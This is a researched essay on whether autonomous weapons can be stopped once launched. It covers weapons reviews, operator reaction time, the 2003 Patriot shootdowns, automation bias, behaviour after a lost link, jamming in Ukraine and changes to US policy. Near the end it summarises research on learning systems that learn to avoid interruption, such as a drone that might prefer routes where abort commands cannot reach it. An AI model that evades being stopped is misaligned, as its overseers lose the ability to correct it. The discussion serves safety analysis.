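The analogy is much weaker on time and distance. The munition in the valley would just meet the 1907 limit for drifting mines if its commander lost control at launch and it became harmless after an hour, but it could still kill the bus passengers after twenty minutes. A mine drifting at two knots travels less than four kilometres in an hour, while a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour could travel 100. The 1996 failure rate would also be far too high. If one munition in ten failed to end its search on time, an army that launched 100 could have ten still searching for targets.

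### What weapons reviews ask

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". It does not mention stopping an attack. Reviewers check the weapon against the rest of international law, so whether they ask about an abort function depends on how they read Article 57. Jensen expects reviewers to test whether an autonomous weapon can cancel an attack. A reviewer who believed that precautions before launch always satisfied Article 57 could approve the same weapon without testing for this.

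Approval in a weapons review also does not make any particular attack lawful. According to the ICRC, reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use. They might approve a munition with no communications link for use against warships on the open sea, but not for use near a road. A commander would still have to take precautions for the place and time of each launch.

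Software complicates these reviews because it can change after approval. The ICRC says a state must carry out a new review if machine learning or another modification affects how the weapon selects or engages targets. For AI that recommends targets to commanders, an article on The Cove proposes a published rule on when a new or retrained model needs another review. It notes that Australia's policy commits the forces to a review at acquisition. An update could easily affect interruptibility, for example by making a munition slower to respond to an abort command or less likely to recognise a civilian bus.

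The United States has no treaty duty under Article 36 but requires legal reviews under its own rules. Jensen admits that states do not always meet their duty to review weapons. Governments rarely publish the results, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon for lacking a way to stop an attack.

### What could settle the question

The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons operate under the real-time supervision of a human who can intervene. This practice would establish a customary duty only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. A navy might keep a crew watching its Phalanx guns only to avoid shooting down its own aircraft. The Harpy would be evidence against such a duty if the states that bought it had concluded in their legal reviews that it needed no means of recall.

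Military manuals would be better evidence of what states believe the law requires if they specified whether the duty to cancel an attack continues after someone activates an autonomous weapon. The legal arguments that governments exchange after a strike goes wrong would also be better evidence. For example, a government might protest that the attacker should have been able to recall the munition, the attacker might reply that the duty had ended at launch, and other states might take sides.

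A court would have to address the duty to cancel an attack if the commander had known about the bus while the munition was still searching and had been unable to stop it. If nobody had known about the bus, the judges could decide the case on whether the commander should have foreseen it, without ruling on that duty.

The UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and no state could veto the request. It did so on nuclear weapons in 1994, but the court did not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. A clearer answer could come from the expert group in Geneva, which the Review Conference of November 2026 told to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The draft could specify whether the duty to cancel an attack continues after the weapon is activated, and whether the weapon's own software may carry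 out that duty.

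## Whether an operator can stop a weapon in time

A duty to cancel an attack protects people only if an operator can do so before the weapon strikes. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene and get a command to the weapon. Air defence crews have done this for decades, and their worst mistakes suggest that lack of time is only part of the difficulty. Some crews had seconds to decide, but one had four minutes and still shot down an airliner.

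### The time available

An operator can stop a weapon only if this condition holds:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit < time left before impact*

For an object flying straight at a steady speed, the time left before it arrives is its distance divided by its speed. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little slower than sound, takes about 67 seconds to cover 20 kilometres but only 5 seconds to cover 1.5 kilometres. If an operator needs ten seconds to notice a problem, fifteen to decide and one to send the command, the total is 26 seconds. That leaves about 41 seconds to spare if the missile first appears at 20 kilometres, but is 21 seconds too long if it first appears at 1.5 kilometres.

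The deadline for stopping a weapon usually comes before impact. The operator of a Switchblade 300 can cancel a strike only until a few seconds before the munition hits. A ship defending itself also has to fire well before the enemy missile arrives. If the ship must destroy the missile at least three kilometres away, and its interceptor takes five seconds to get there, the operator has about 52 seconds to decide, not the full 67 before impact. An operator who suspects that the approaching object is an airliner must confirm this within that time, or abort the interceptor in flight if the system allows it.

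An operator can stop the American Patriot air defence system from firing. Hawley (2017), who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist and air defence specialist, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator halts it. If the operator runs out of time in semi-automatic mode, an enemy missile may get through. In automatic mode, Patriot will fire at whatever it has classified as a threat, which may be a friendly aircraft.

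Stopping a weapon in time becomes harder when one person supervises many weapons. Suppose ten munitions find targets at the same moment, each a little over a minute from impact, and the operator takes 15 seconds to check each target. The operator can check four before impact, so the other six munitions strike without review, although each has a working abort link and a human supervisor.

Spreading the checks out over time helps only up to a point. If each munition finds a possible target every five minutes and each check takes 15 seconds, ten munitions keep the operator busy half the time and twenty keep them busy constantly. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested a similar job on 42 US Navy personnel in a study published in 2007. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. Performance fell significantly at 16 missiles,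 and the researchers suggested that it begins to suffer once an operator is busy about 70 percent of the time. The operator in the example would reach that level with 14 munitions. The limit for a real weapon could be much lower, because the Navy participants were replanning missions, not looking for the missiles' mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much busier skies, and the Army at first told its crews not to use the mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that relying on the mode would lead to trouble.

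During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without the airmen knowing. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

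The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crew also had little other information, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached headquarters by radio through another battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters. It says the crew, not the computer, launched the missile.

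*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time available for the same decision at less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, but the gap is important because an operator who needed 26 seconds could have stopped the attack within the British figure but not within Hawley's. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures when it fired.

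After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. Crews kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On April 2, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher could fire without a further order, and one did. There was no ballistic missile to hit, so the interceptor's seeker found a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

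Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, according to a 2004 news report by Thomas Ricks reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was a weak check if they were all relying on Patriot radars and software.

This second case bears most directly on interruptibility, because the operators could have aborted the interceptor. An Army board decided that the officer had enough evidence after launch to abort it, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls that hindsight and doubts that the launch crew ever knew it had engaged an F/A-18. If he is right, the abort function worked, but nobody had a reason to use it.

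The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which never came. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate can make a large share of alarms false. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, yet two of the 11 American engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Operators who trusted the system because it nearly always identified aircraft correctly would have trusted it far too much when it identified a target as a missile.

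The board wanted more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for a fix to the identification system, which had performed poorly in exercises for years. The British inquiry thought Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq actually had. An Army board, quoted by Hawley, called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

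But the automation also protected people. Eight of the nine engagements against Iraqi missiles succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of those missiles caused damage or casualties. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get authorisation first, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

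### Experiments on automation bias

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A person watching a reliable machine may stop looking for errors, or may accept the machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

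Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for two kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that they split 80 student volunteers into two groups, one with only instruments and one that also had a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The group with only instruments did better at monitoring. Volunteers with the computer missed events that it failed to point out (omission errors) and followed its wrong recommendations (commission errors).

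Automated aids can also improve people's performance. A related study, *Automation*, compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. People with the aid made omission errors when it missed an event, but they did modestly better on all the other events. Whether an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how bad the failures are. A missed warning in a simulator harms no one, but an air defence crew that accepts one wrong classification can kill everyone on an airliner.

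Adding a second person may not help much. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong directives. Training that explained automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directives, but no less likely to miss events. For weapons, this suggests that operators can learn to question an alarm more easily than to notice something the screen has left out, such as a bus that the software did not recognise.

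In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from either a human or an AI. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. The version published in 2024 reports that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

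This pattern gives armies some reason for hope, because they can choose and train their operators. It also suggests that a short introductory course could do harm by teaching operators enough to trust a system but not enough to doubt it. But the experiment did not follow the same people as they learned, so it cannot show that training would move a person along the curve.

All these experiments are limited evidence about present weapons. The students used a basic simulator, had not spent months learning a weapon's faults, and were not under fire. The 1999 aid monitored a few instruments, while a modern targeting system can combine many sensors and recognise far more kinds of object. Better software will probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch because operators would rarely meet them. Software that can explain its recommendations might expose a weak inference,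 or make a wrong one more convincing. The older experiments did not test any of this, or measure whether an operator could abort a munition already on its way, which requires both doubting the machine and acting before it is too late to abort.

### Have operators kept only a nominal role?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence crews already have less control than governments claim. They catalogued 28 systems and studied several shootdowns in detail. In their account, each upgrade automates another task, until the operator mostly watches. They describe the result as "minimal but impossibly complex roles", in which operators get less practice and understand less about how the system reaches its decisions, but still have to take over when it fails, often within seconds.

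Bode and Watts also argue that if governments treat this sort of supervision as normal, it may become the accepted meaning of human control before the Geneva talks can define it. They would require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it goes wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions. They think operators should also be able to abort an attack, but they would not accept an abort button alone as sufficient.

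| Shootdown | Time to decide | What the crew believed it saw | What might have corrected the mistake | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, by the USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | About four minutes | A fighter descending towards the ship | The ship's own system, which showed the aircraft climbing | 290 |
| British Tornado, by Patriot, 2003 | One minute, or under ten seconds | An anti-radiation missile | Waiting, or a wider view of the airspace | 2 |
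| US Navy F/A-18, by Patriot, 2003 | Disputed | A ballistic missile | Recognising the false track and aborting the interceptor | 1 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, by an Iranian Tor-M1, 2020 | About ten seconds | A cruise missile | The aircraft's speed, height and civilian route | 176 |

The *Vincennes* case shows why extra time may not be enough. The crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the ship's Aegis combat system had changed the airliner's track number without the captain realising. The old number now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Another American warship, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis system. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

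These cases support the claim that operators often lack the information or understanding to use their authority well, but they are weaker evidence that a veto is useless. The *Vincennes* crew fired the missiles itself after misreading a system that was displaying the right information. The crew that shot down the Tornado also launched the missile itself, and Bode and Watts think the Iranian system was probably in manual mode. Of the four shootdowns, only the F/A-18's clearly involved a weapon that fired because nobody stopped it.

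Bode and Watts also chose cases that ended in disaster, as a study of failure must. When an operator notices an airliner and stops the system from firing, there is usually no public inquiry, so nobody has a count of such cases or can say how often operators succeed. The study shows that supervision can be nominal, even in armies that insist on it, but not that it usually is.

### Better displays, training and narrower tasks

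Defenders of human supervision reply that these were failures of design and preparation, which militaries can correct. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns to the way the military acquires and develops software. On this view, blaming the operator or the idea of supervision overlooks the decisions that made the operator's job so hard. Hawley agrees about the cause. The Pentagon usually settles requirements early and leaves most testing until late, when engineers have little freedom to change a design that confuses its users.

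Displays are the easiest part to improve. After 1988 the US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis interface to remove obvious sources of error. Thales, which makes the Crotale air defence system, says the system's infrared camera lets an operator see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, whereas radar shows only a mark on a screen. A camera is valuable because it gives the operator evidence that does not depend on the radar's classification, which a sharper radar icon would not do.

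Even so, mistakes have continued on ships with the redesigned system. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after Houthi forces fired drones and cruise missiles at its strike group. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some systemic. The shootdown shows that decades of improvement have not removed the risk, although one accident is not enough to show that the displays failed.

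The case for better training starts with how poorly Patriot crews had been trained. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that crews had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not make training much longer, and it still reassigned operators before they became expert.

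In a later trial of upgraded Patriot software, Hawley writes, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached their training objectives, so the trial mainly shows that the Army had still not trained them properly, and it does not prove that training cannot solve the problem. Hawley has become pessimistic. In *Patriot Wars* he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation", while accepting that a mass missile attack may leave no alternative to automation. His early warnings proved right, which lends weight to his judgment, but he has spent much of his career studying one troubled system.

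Narrowing the machine's task has the best support. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have kept the Tornado from matching them, whatever the crew thought or did. But criteria that are too tight will miss a real missile that flies a little more slowly or at a different angle than expected. A narrower task also takes effect mostly before the operator sees anything, so it improves control over the weapon but is not evidence that the operator's veto is effective. The standby rule after the Tornado's loss shows the risk of adding a human check without simplifying the job. It gave the officer one more decision to make, and the effect of the order depended on a mode that he or she did not know about or had forgotten.

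### Where a veto can protect people

A veto offers the most protection when an operator supervises one munition or very few, has live video of the target, and has at least half a minute to act. A loitering munition can meet these conditions as long as its data link works.

An operator's veto cannot prevent the first mistaken shot by a weapon that must fire within about five seconds, such as a ship's gun at close range. Nor can an operator stop a homing missile that cannot be recalled, and one person supervising many munitions that strike together can do very little. In these cases, the safety of people near the target depends on what designers and commanders decided beforehand. Even with plenty of time, an operator can do little to catch a mistake if they see only the software's conclusion.

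Weapons between these extremes are harder to judge. They include Patriot-type defences, which give the operator up to a minute to decide, and small groups of munitions that send back pictures. A trial, rather than arguments about whether the human is "on the loop", could settle how well supervision of these weapons works.

A trial of whether operators can stop a weapon in time would use ordinary crews, not the developer's experts, on full shifts in which almost nothing happens. At unpredictable moments, the testers would make the system select a wrong target, such as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder or a tank with civilians beside it. They would record how many of these attacks the crew stopped while an abort was still possible. They would also count the real threats that the crew wrongly stopped the system from attacking, since an operator who vetoed everything would stop every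 wrong attack. Repeating the trial with more weapons per operator would show how many one person can reliably supervise.

The test need not be huge. Testers could plant one mistake in each of 60 eight-hour shifts. If the crews caught all 60, the testers could be about 95 percent confident that crews would miss fewer than one in 20 under the same conditions. If they caught only 40, a government could hardly treat the supervisor as the main protection for people near the target. The Pentagon could use such results to decide which defensive weapons should get the exemption from senior review that it grants to supervised systems.

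## What a weapon should do when contact with its operator is lost

Even with live video and half a minute to act, an operator can call off a loitering munition only if the command reaches it. If an enemy jams the link, the munition will do what its designers and users set it up to do. It may abandon the attack, finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen, or keep looking for targets by itself. In 2012 the Pentagon barred the last option for some drones, but its 2023 directive omits that rule.

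### Why a stop command fails under jamming

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that a weapon's receiver uses. The noise only has to be strong enough at the receiver to drown out the command. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so for two transmitters of equal power:

*noise ÷ command = (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²*

If a munition is 20 kilometres from its operator and 2 kilometres from a jammer, the jammer's noise is 100 times as strong as the operator's command. An attacking munition flies away from its operator and towards the enemy, so the link is often worst in the last minute, when the camera has its best view of the target. Engineers can make the link harder to jam with directional antennas or frequency hopping. But hills also block radio signals, and an operator may have to stop transmitting to avoid being found.

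An ordinary stop button fails dangerously when contact is lost, because the attack goes ahead unless a stop message arrives. Designers can instead have the operator's station send a short permission signal every second, and have the munition break off when the signals stop. Jamming would then end the attack, but it would also give the enemy an easy defence against every munition designed this way.

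Designers also have to choose how long the signal must be missing before the weapon treats the link as lost. With a two-second limit, a munition might abandon its attack whenever a row of trees blocks the signal. But a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in 30 seconds, so a limit that long could let it strike before the lost-link rule took effect.

### Return, wait, self-destruct or carry on

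| Behaviour after losing contact | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set place | The attack fails, and the flight home may reveal the launch crew | Low, unless the armed munition crashes on the way |
| Circle and wait | The munition burns fuel and is exposed to air defences | Low at first, but the munition must come down somewhere |
| Destroy itself | The munition is lost, and an enemy can destroy many more by jamming | Debris or an explosion, depending on where it happens |
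| Continue against a target already chosen | Small, if the target stays in view | Nobody can react if civilians arrive, and the software may switch to a similar object |
| Go on searching | Smallest, although the munition may strike decoys or friendly forces | Highest, because no person has seen the target or its surroundings |

A weapon can combine several of these behaviours. For example, a munition might finish its attack if an operator had already chosen the target. If not, it might climb, wait two minutes for the link to recover, then fly to an empty field and destroy itself. The munition needs enough fuel for this and a way to navigate without satellite signals, since an enemy may be jamming those as well as the link.

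Breaking off an attack is not always the safest choice for civilians. A munition that abandons its dive two seconds before hitting a tank may crash into the next street and protect nobody. When contact fails therefore matters as much as the rule for how the weapon responds. If nobody has chosen a target yet, ending the mission protects everyone in the area, and the army loses one munition.

### The sentence missing from the 2023 directive

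In 2012 the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on board or integrated with unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would engage only targets that an authorised human operator had already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish its attack on a truck the operator had chosen, but could not select and attack another one.

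The Department of Defense's 2023 text omits the sentence and, in the corresponding place, exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they are "without any modes of operation" in which they are meant to function autonomously. A drone built to choose new targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs approval before development and again before fielding.

The deletion therefore changes less than it appears to. The 2012 rule already allowed exceptions, because the same directive let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside it. Under both versions, a drone designed to keep hunting after it loses contact would go to the same committee for approval.

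| Case | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| A drone loses contact and finishes its attack on a chosen target | No senior review | No senior review |
| Designers build the drone to find new targets after losing contact | Senior review | Senior review |
| The drone finds a new target after losing contact because of a design flaw | Breaks the specific rule on lost communications | Covered only by general duties to test the weapon and reduce failures |
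| A supervised gun on an uncrewed vessel defends the vessel | Senior review | Exempt if it fires only at materiel |

The versions differ most when the drone does something its designers did not intend. The 2012 rule prohibited certain behaviour whatever the drone's users intended, and it specified a failure that testers could easily reproduce by switching off the radio. The new wording depends on which modes somebody intended, so a programme office might point to written procedures that forbid operators to let the drone search alone, which would not have been enough under the 2012 rule.

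An uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to shut the gun down by hand. In his commentary on the directive, Scharre points out that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles also isn't limited to intercepting sudden or massed attacks, as the exemption for crewed ones is. But operators must be able to stop the gun when it fails, and the Pentagon counts signal jamming as a cause of failure. This suggests that a gun relying on a radio link should stop firing when the link fails, although this is not explicit in the directive.

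The Pentagon does not appear to have explained the deletion in public. When it announced the new version, it attributed the update to changes in the department and the world, and to rules on reissuing directives. Neither Scharre's commentary nor the 2023 review by Human Rights Watch discusses the missing sentence. The most likely explanation is that the drafters thought the phrase about modes made the sentence redundant.

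They may also have wanted more freedom to build weapons that work under jamming. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, gives the war in Ukraine as one reason for the update, because it showed how electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems. Such disruption is a reason to want more autonomy, but he does not connect it to this sentence. Restoring the sentence would barely restrict the Pentagon, since senior officials could still approve exceptions.

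### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, describes how the contest between jammers and drone operators led both armies in Ukraine to guide drones through fibre-optic cables. Radio jamming does not affect a cable, so the operator can still call off the attack. But the cable limits the drone's range, and both sides were already developing countermeasures. The next step was software that can recognise a target and steer into it with little human help.

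CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Its figures are consistent, since a 12 percent success rate means about eight attempts per hit and a 75 percent rate means fewer than one and a half.

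The figures are rough. CSIS calls the improvement three- to fourfold, but its ranges would allow as much as eightfold. Some of its sources make these drones. Ukrainian forces expected the drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at a precise point, so one that lands ten metres from a gun may count as a success even if it damages the house beside it.

The improvement in hit rates came from navigation, not from letting drones choose whom to attack. People still decided whether to engage when CSIS published its study in early 2025. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The hit rates are strong evidence for letting a drone finish an attack after contact is lost, but they are not evidence for letting it search for targets on its own.

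Recognising targets from farther away also lengthens the time during which nobody can intervene. The range at which a drone's software could recognise and lock on to a target grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. An operator can therefore choose the target before the drone enters the jamming. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone might fly without supervision for 36 seconds instead of 11, which is long enough for a car to pull up beside the target.

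#### The V2U and the upgraded Shahed

Russia's V2U is the best-known drone in the war in Ukraine that may select its own targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, found a good camera and an American Jetson Orin module, a small computer that can run AI models, in the munition. The HUR thinks the V2U navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground. A downward-pointing laser sensor may help it match the shape of the terrain.

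The HUR also stated that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The parts alone cannot prove this claim about the software, because navigation would require the same camera and computer. Calibre Defence, a trade publication, accepts that the V2U could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its models were well trained, but warns that the assessment probably has "a lot of nuance".

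OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises Ukrainian press reports from September 2025. According to these reports, V2U drones without a communication link had injured people at a market. If the software chose the market, this would be one of the first known cases of an autonomous weapon injuring civilians. But the entry is an automated summary of news articles and does not establish whether the software chose these people, misidentified something else as a target or flew to a place that a Russian operator had entered before launch. In all three cases, nobody could have called off a drone that had no link.

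The evidence on the Shahed, a long-range attack drone, is similar. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reports that the HUR found a Jetson computer in an upgraded version. The agency believes the computer lets the drone recognise targets and guide itself into them despite jamming. A person could still have chosen the target that the drone recognises in the last stage of its flight.

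The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, was more sceptical about AI drones on both sides. It found that the drones still needed an operator to identify a target or adapt the software to new conditions, and generally needed some communication. Recognition software has improved since then, so the finding is a weak guide to what drones can do now. Public evidence on the V2U has improved much less. In July 2026, Just Security still wrote only that the V2U can "reportedly" select and engage targets with AI.

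#### Operation Spiderweb

There is better evidence that humans chose the targets in Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields. According to Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the quadcopters could finish the attack by themselves if they lost the signal.

This account describes what the drones could do, but it does not establish how many lost contact or whether any picked a different aircraft from the one its operator expected. If the drones attacked only aircraft in the groups that operators had selected, the raid would have complied even with the Pentagon's 2012 rule. A drone would have broken that rule if it lost its signal, found no bomber in its group and looked for one elsewhere.

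### Whether a weapon beyond recall may search

Horowitz makes the military case against requiring a link to the operator. The United States is preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific in which its forces could not rely on communications. He imagines a missile fired into an area where no signal can reach it. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds an enemy aircraft with its own camera and software. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but in his view an accountable person has still decided to use it, as with the AIM-120 missiles already in service.

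If every autonomous weapon needed a working link to its operator, an enemy could protect its ships and aircraft with jammers instead of having to shoot the weapons down. Letting a weapon finish an attack on a target the operator has already chosen only partly solves this problem, because jamming may cover the whole area and prevent the operator from ever seeing the target. The case for letting weapons search for targets alone is strongest in that situation.

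The opposing argument starts from the fact that nobody can correct the weapon once contact has gone. Its users should therefore confine it by time, area and type of target. Suppose that buses pass an enemy vehicle at random times, on average *r* times an hour. The chance that at least one arrives during *t* hours is:

*1 − e^(−rt)*

With an average of three buses an hour, the chance that at least one comes near the target is about 3 percent during a 36-second final approach, 39 percent during a ten-minute search and 95 percent during an hour. These numbers are invented, and a bus near the target does not always make the attack unlawful, but the example illustrates how limits on time, area and target can each partly replace a stop button. A shorter search reduces the time *t*. A better choice of area and target reduces the arrival rate *r*, which is close to zero for buses around a warship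 on the open sea.

American policy is partly consistent with this argument. Scharre reads the 2023 directive as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". But the directive sets no maximum duration or area, so a weapon that searched a populated valley for an hour could comply if its commander intended it to.

Limits on time and area also have to work under jamming. An onboard clock can enforce a time limit without a signal, but a weapon can enforce an area limit only as accurately as it knows its position. The V2U reportedly navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, a method that could help a weapon stay inside its area when satellite signals fail. An army that uses this method to reach targets through jamming has little basis for claiming that it can't enforce a boundary under the same conditions.

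The two arguments conflict less over the sea and in the air than on land. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner". He expects them to identify ships and aircraft more reliably than individual people, and thinks an autonomous tank would probably need much more human oversight. Requiring every weapon to stay in contact with its operator would rule out weapons that could be used with little danger to civilians. Near towns and roads, the evidence from Ukraine supports a stricter rule. A weapon that loses contact there should finish an attack only if a person has already chosen it, and otherwise abort. An army would lose some targets under this rule, but it would keep the large gain in hit rates that CSIS reported.

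### Protecting the stop channel

A stop command can create a security weakness. An enemy who learned to forge it could disarm a whole fleet, and one who broke into the operator's station could block the real command. An enemy might also record a real command and replay it later. Engineers can guard against forgery with a secret cryptographic key, and against replay by making each message valid only once. Neither measure helps against jamming, and a crew with the wrong key cannot stop its own weapon.

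An intruder can do more damage through the channel used to stop an attack if that channel has other functions. If it can only stop the attack, the army loses a munition to a forged command. If it can also change the target or restart the search, an intruder might turn the weapon on the people who launched it. A forged self-destruct command could also harm the crew if the munition is still near them. Keeping the stop function separate from the channel that assigns targets is therefore safer, although it adds weight and cost to a cheap drone.

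A captured munition may also reveal how its commands work. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt the software on their drones to make it harder for Russia to copy. Such encryption could also make it harder to find flaws in the stop function.

The Pentagon requires repeated cybersecurity tests and protection against tampering. In 2012 it referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", but its 2023 directive refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". Human Rights Watch criticised the removal of the word "control". An unnamed defence official told a briefing that the change was for "technical accuracy", because people had asked how control differed from judgment. The newer phrase may cover more, since an intruder can interfere with a stop command without taking control of the weapon.

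Even a secure channel might not be enough if a weapon's training has taught it to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In their example, a robot earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns less outdoors and may learn to stay in. A system is safely interruptible if such interruptions do not change what it learns to do when nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, has this property under certain conditions, and that another, Sarsa, can be modified to have it. A drone trained in simulation to maximise hits could have the same problem as the robot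 if each abort lost it a reward, and might learn to prefer routes behind hills, where commands do not arrive. Software that only matches shapes and does not learn from aborted attacks would not have this problem. The Pentagon requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could include learned avoidance, but neither its directive nor any other published weapons policy appears to include a specific test for it. Testers could train one copy of the software with aborts and another without, then check whether the first spends more time out of radio contact.

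## Who sets the limits and who may switch a system off in the United States

Directive 3000.09 sets out the American rules on how weapons are tested and who must approve them, and the secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Two other sources of limits came into dispute in 2026. Senators drafted a law that would require operators to be able to step in, and the AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. The refusal also raised the question of whether a supplier may hold the power to disable a system that soldiers rely on.

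### Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive. No new version was public by early December. Trump wanted the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and to fit a broader policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He did not specify whether the directive should keep its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

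The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system works and its "outcomes", and to take corrective steps "as needed". An operator who watches a munition's camera and can abort the strike clearly has this ability. An analyst who studies last week's strikes and orders a software fix might also have it, because "outcomes" can include finished attacks and "as needed" sets no deadline. The definition also does not specify who must act.

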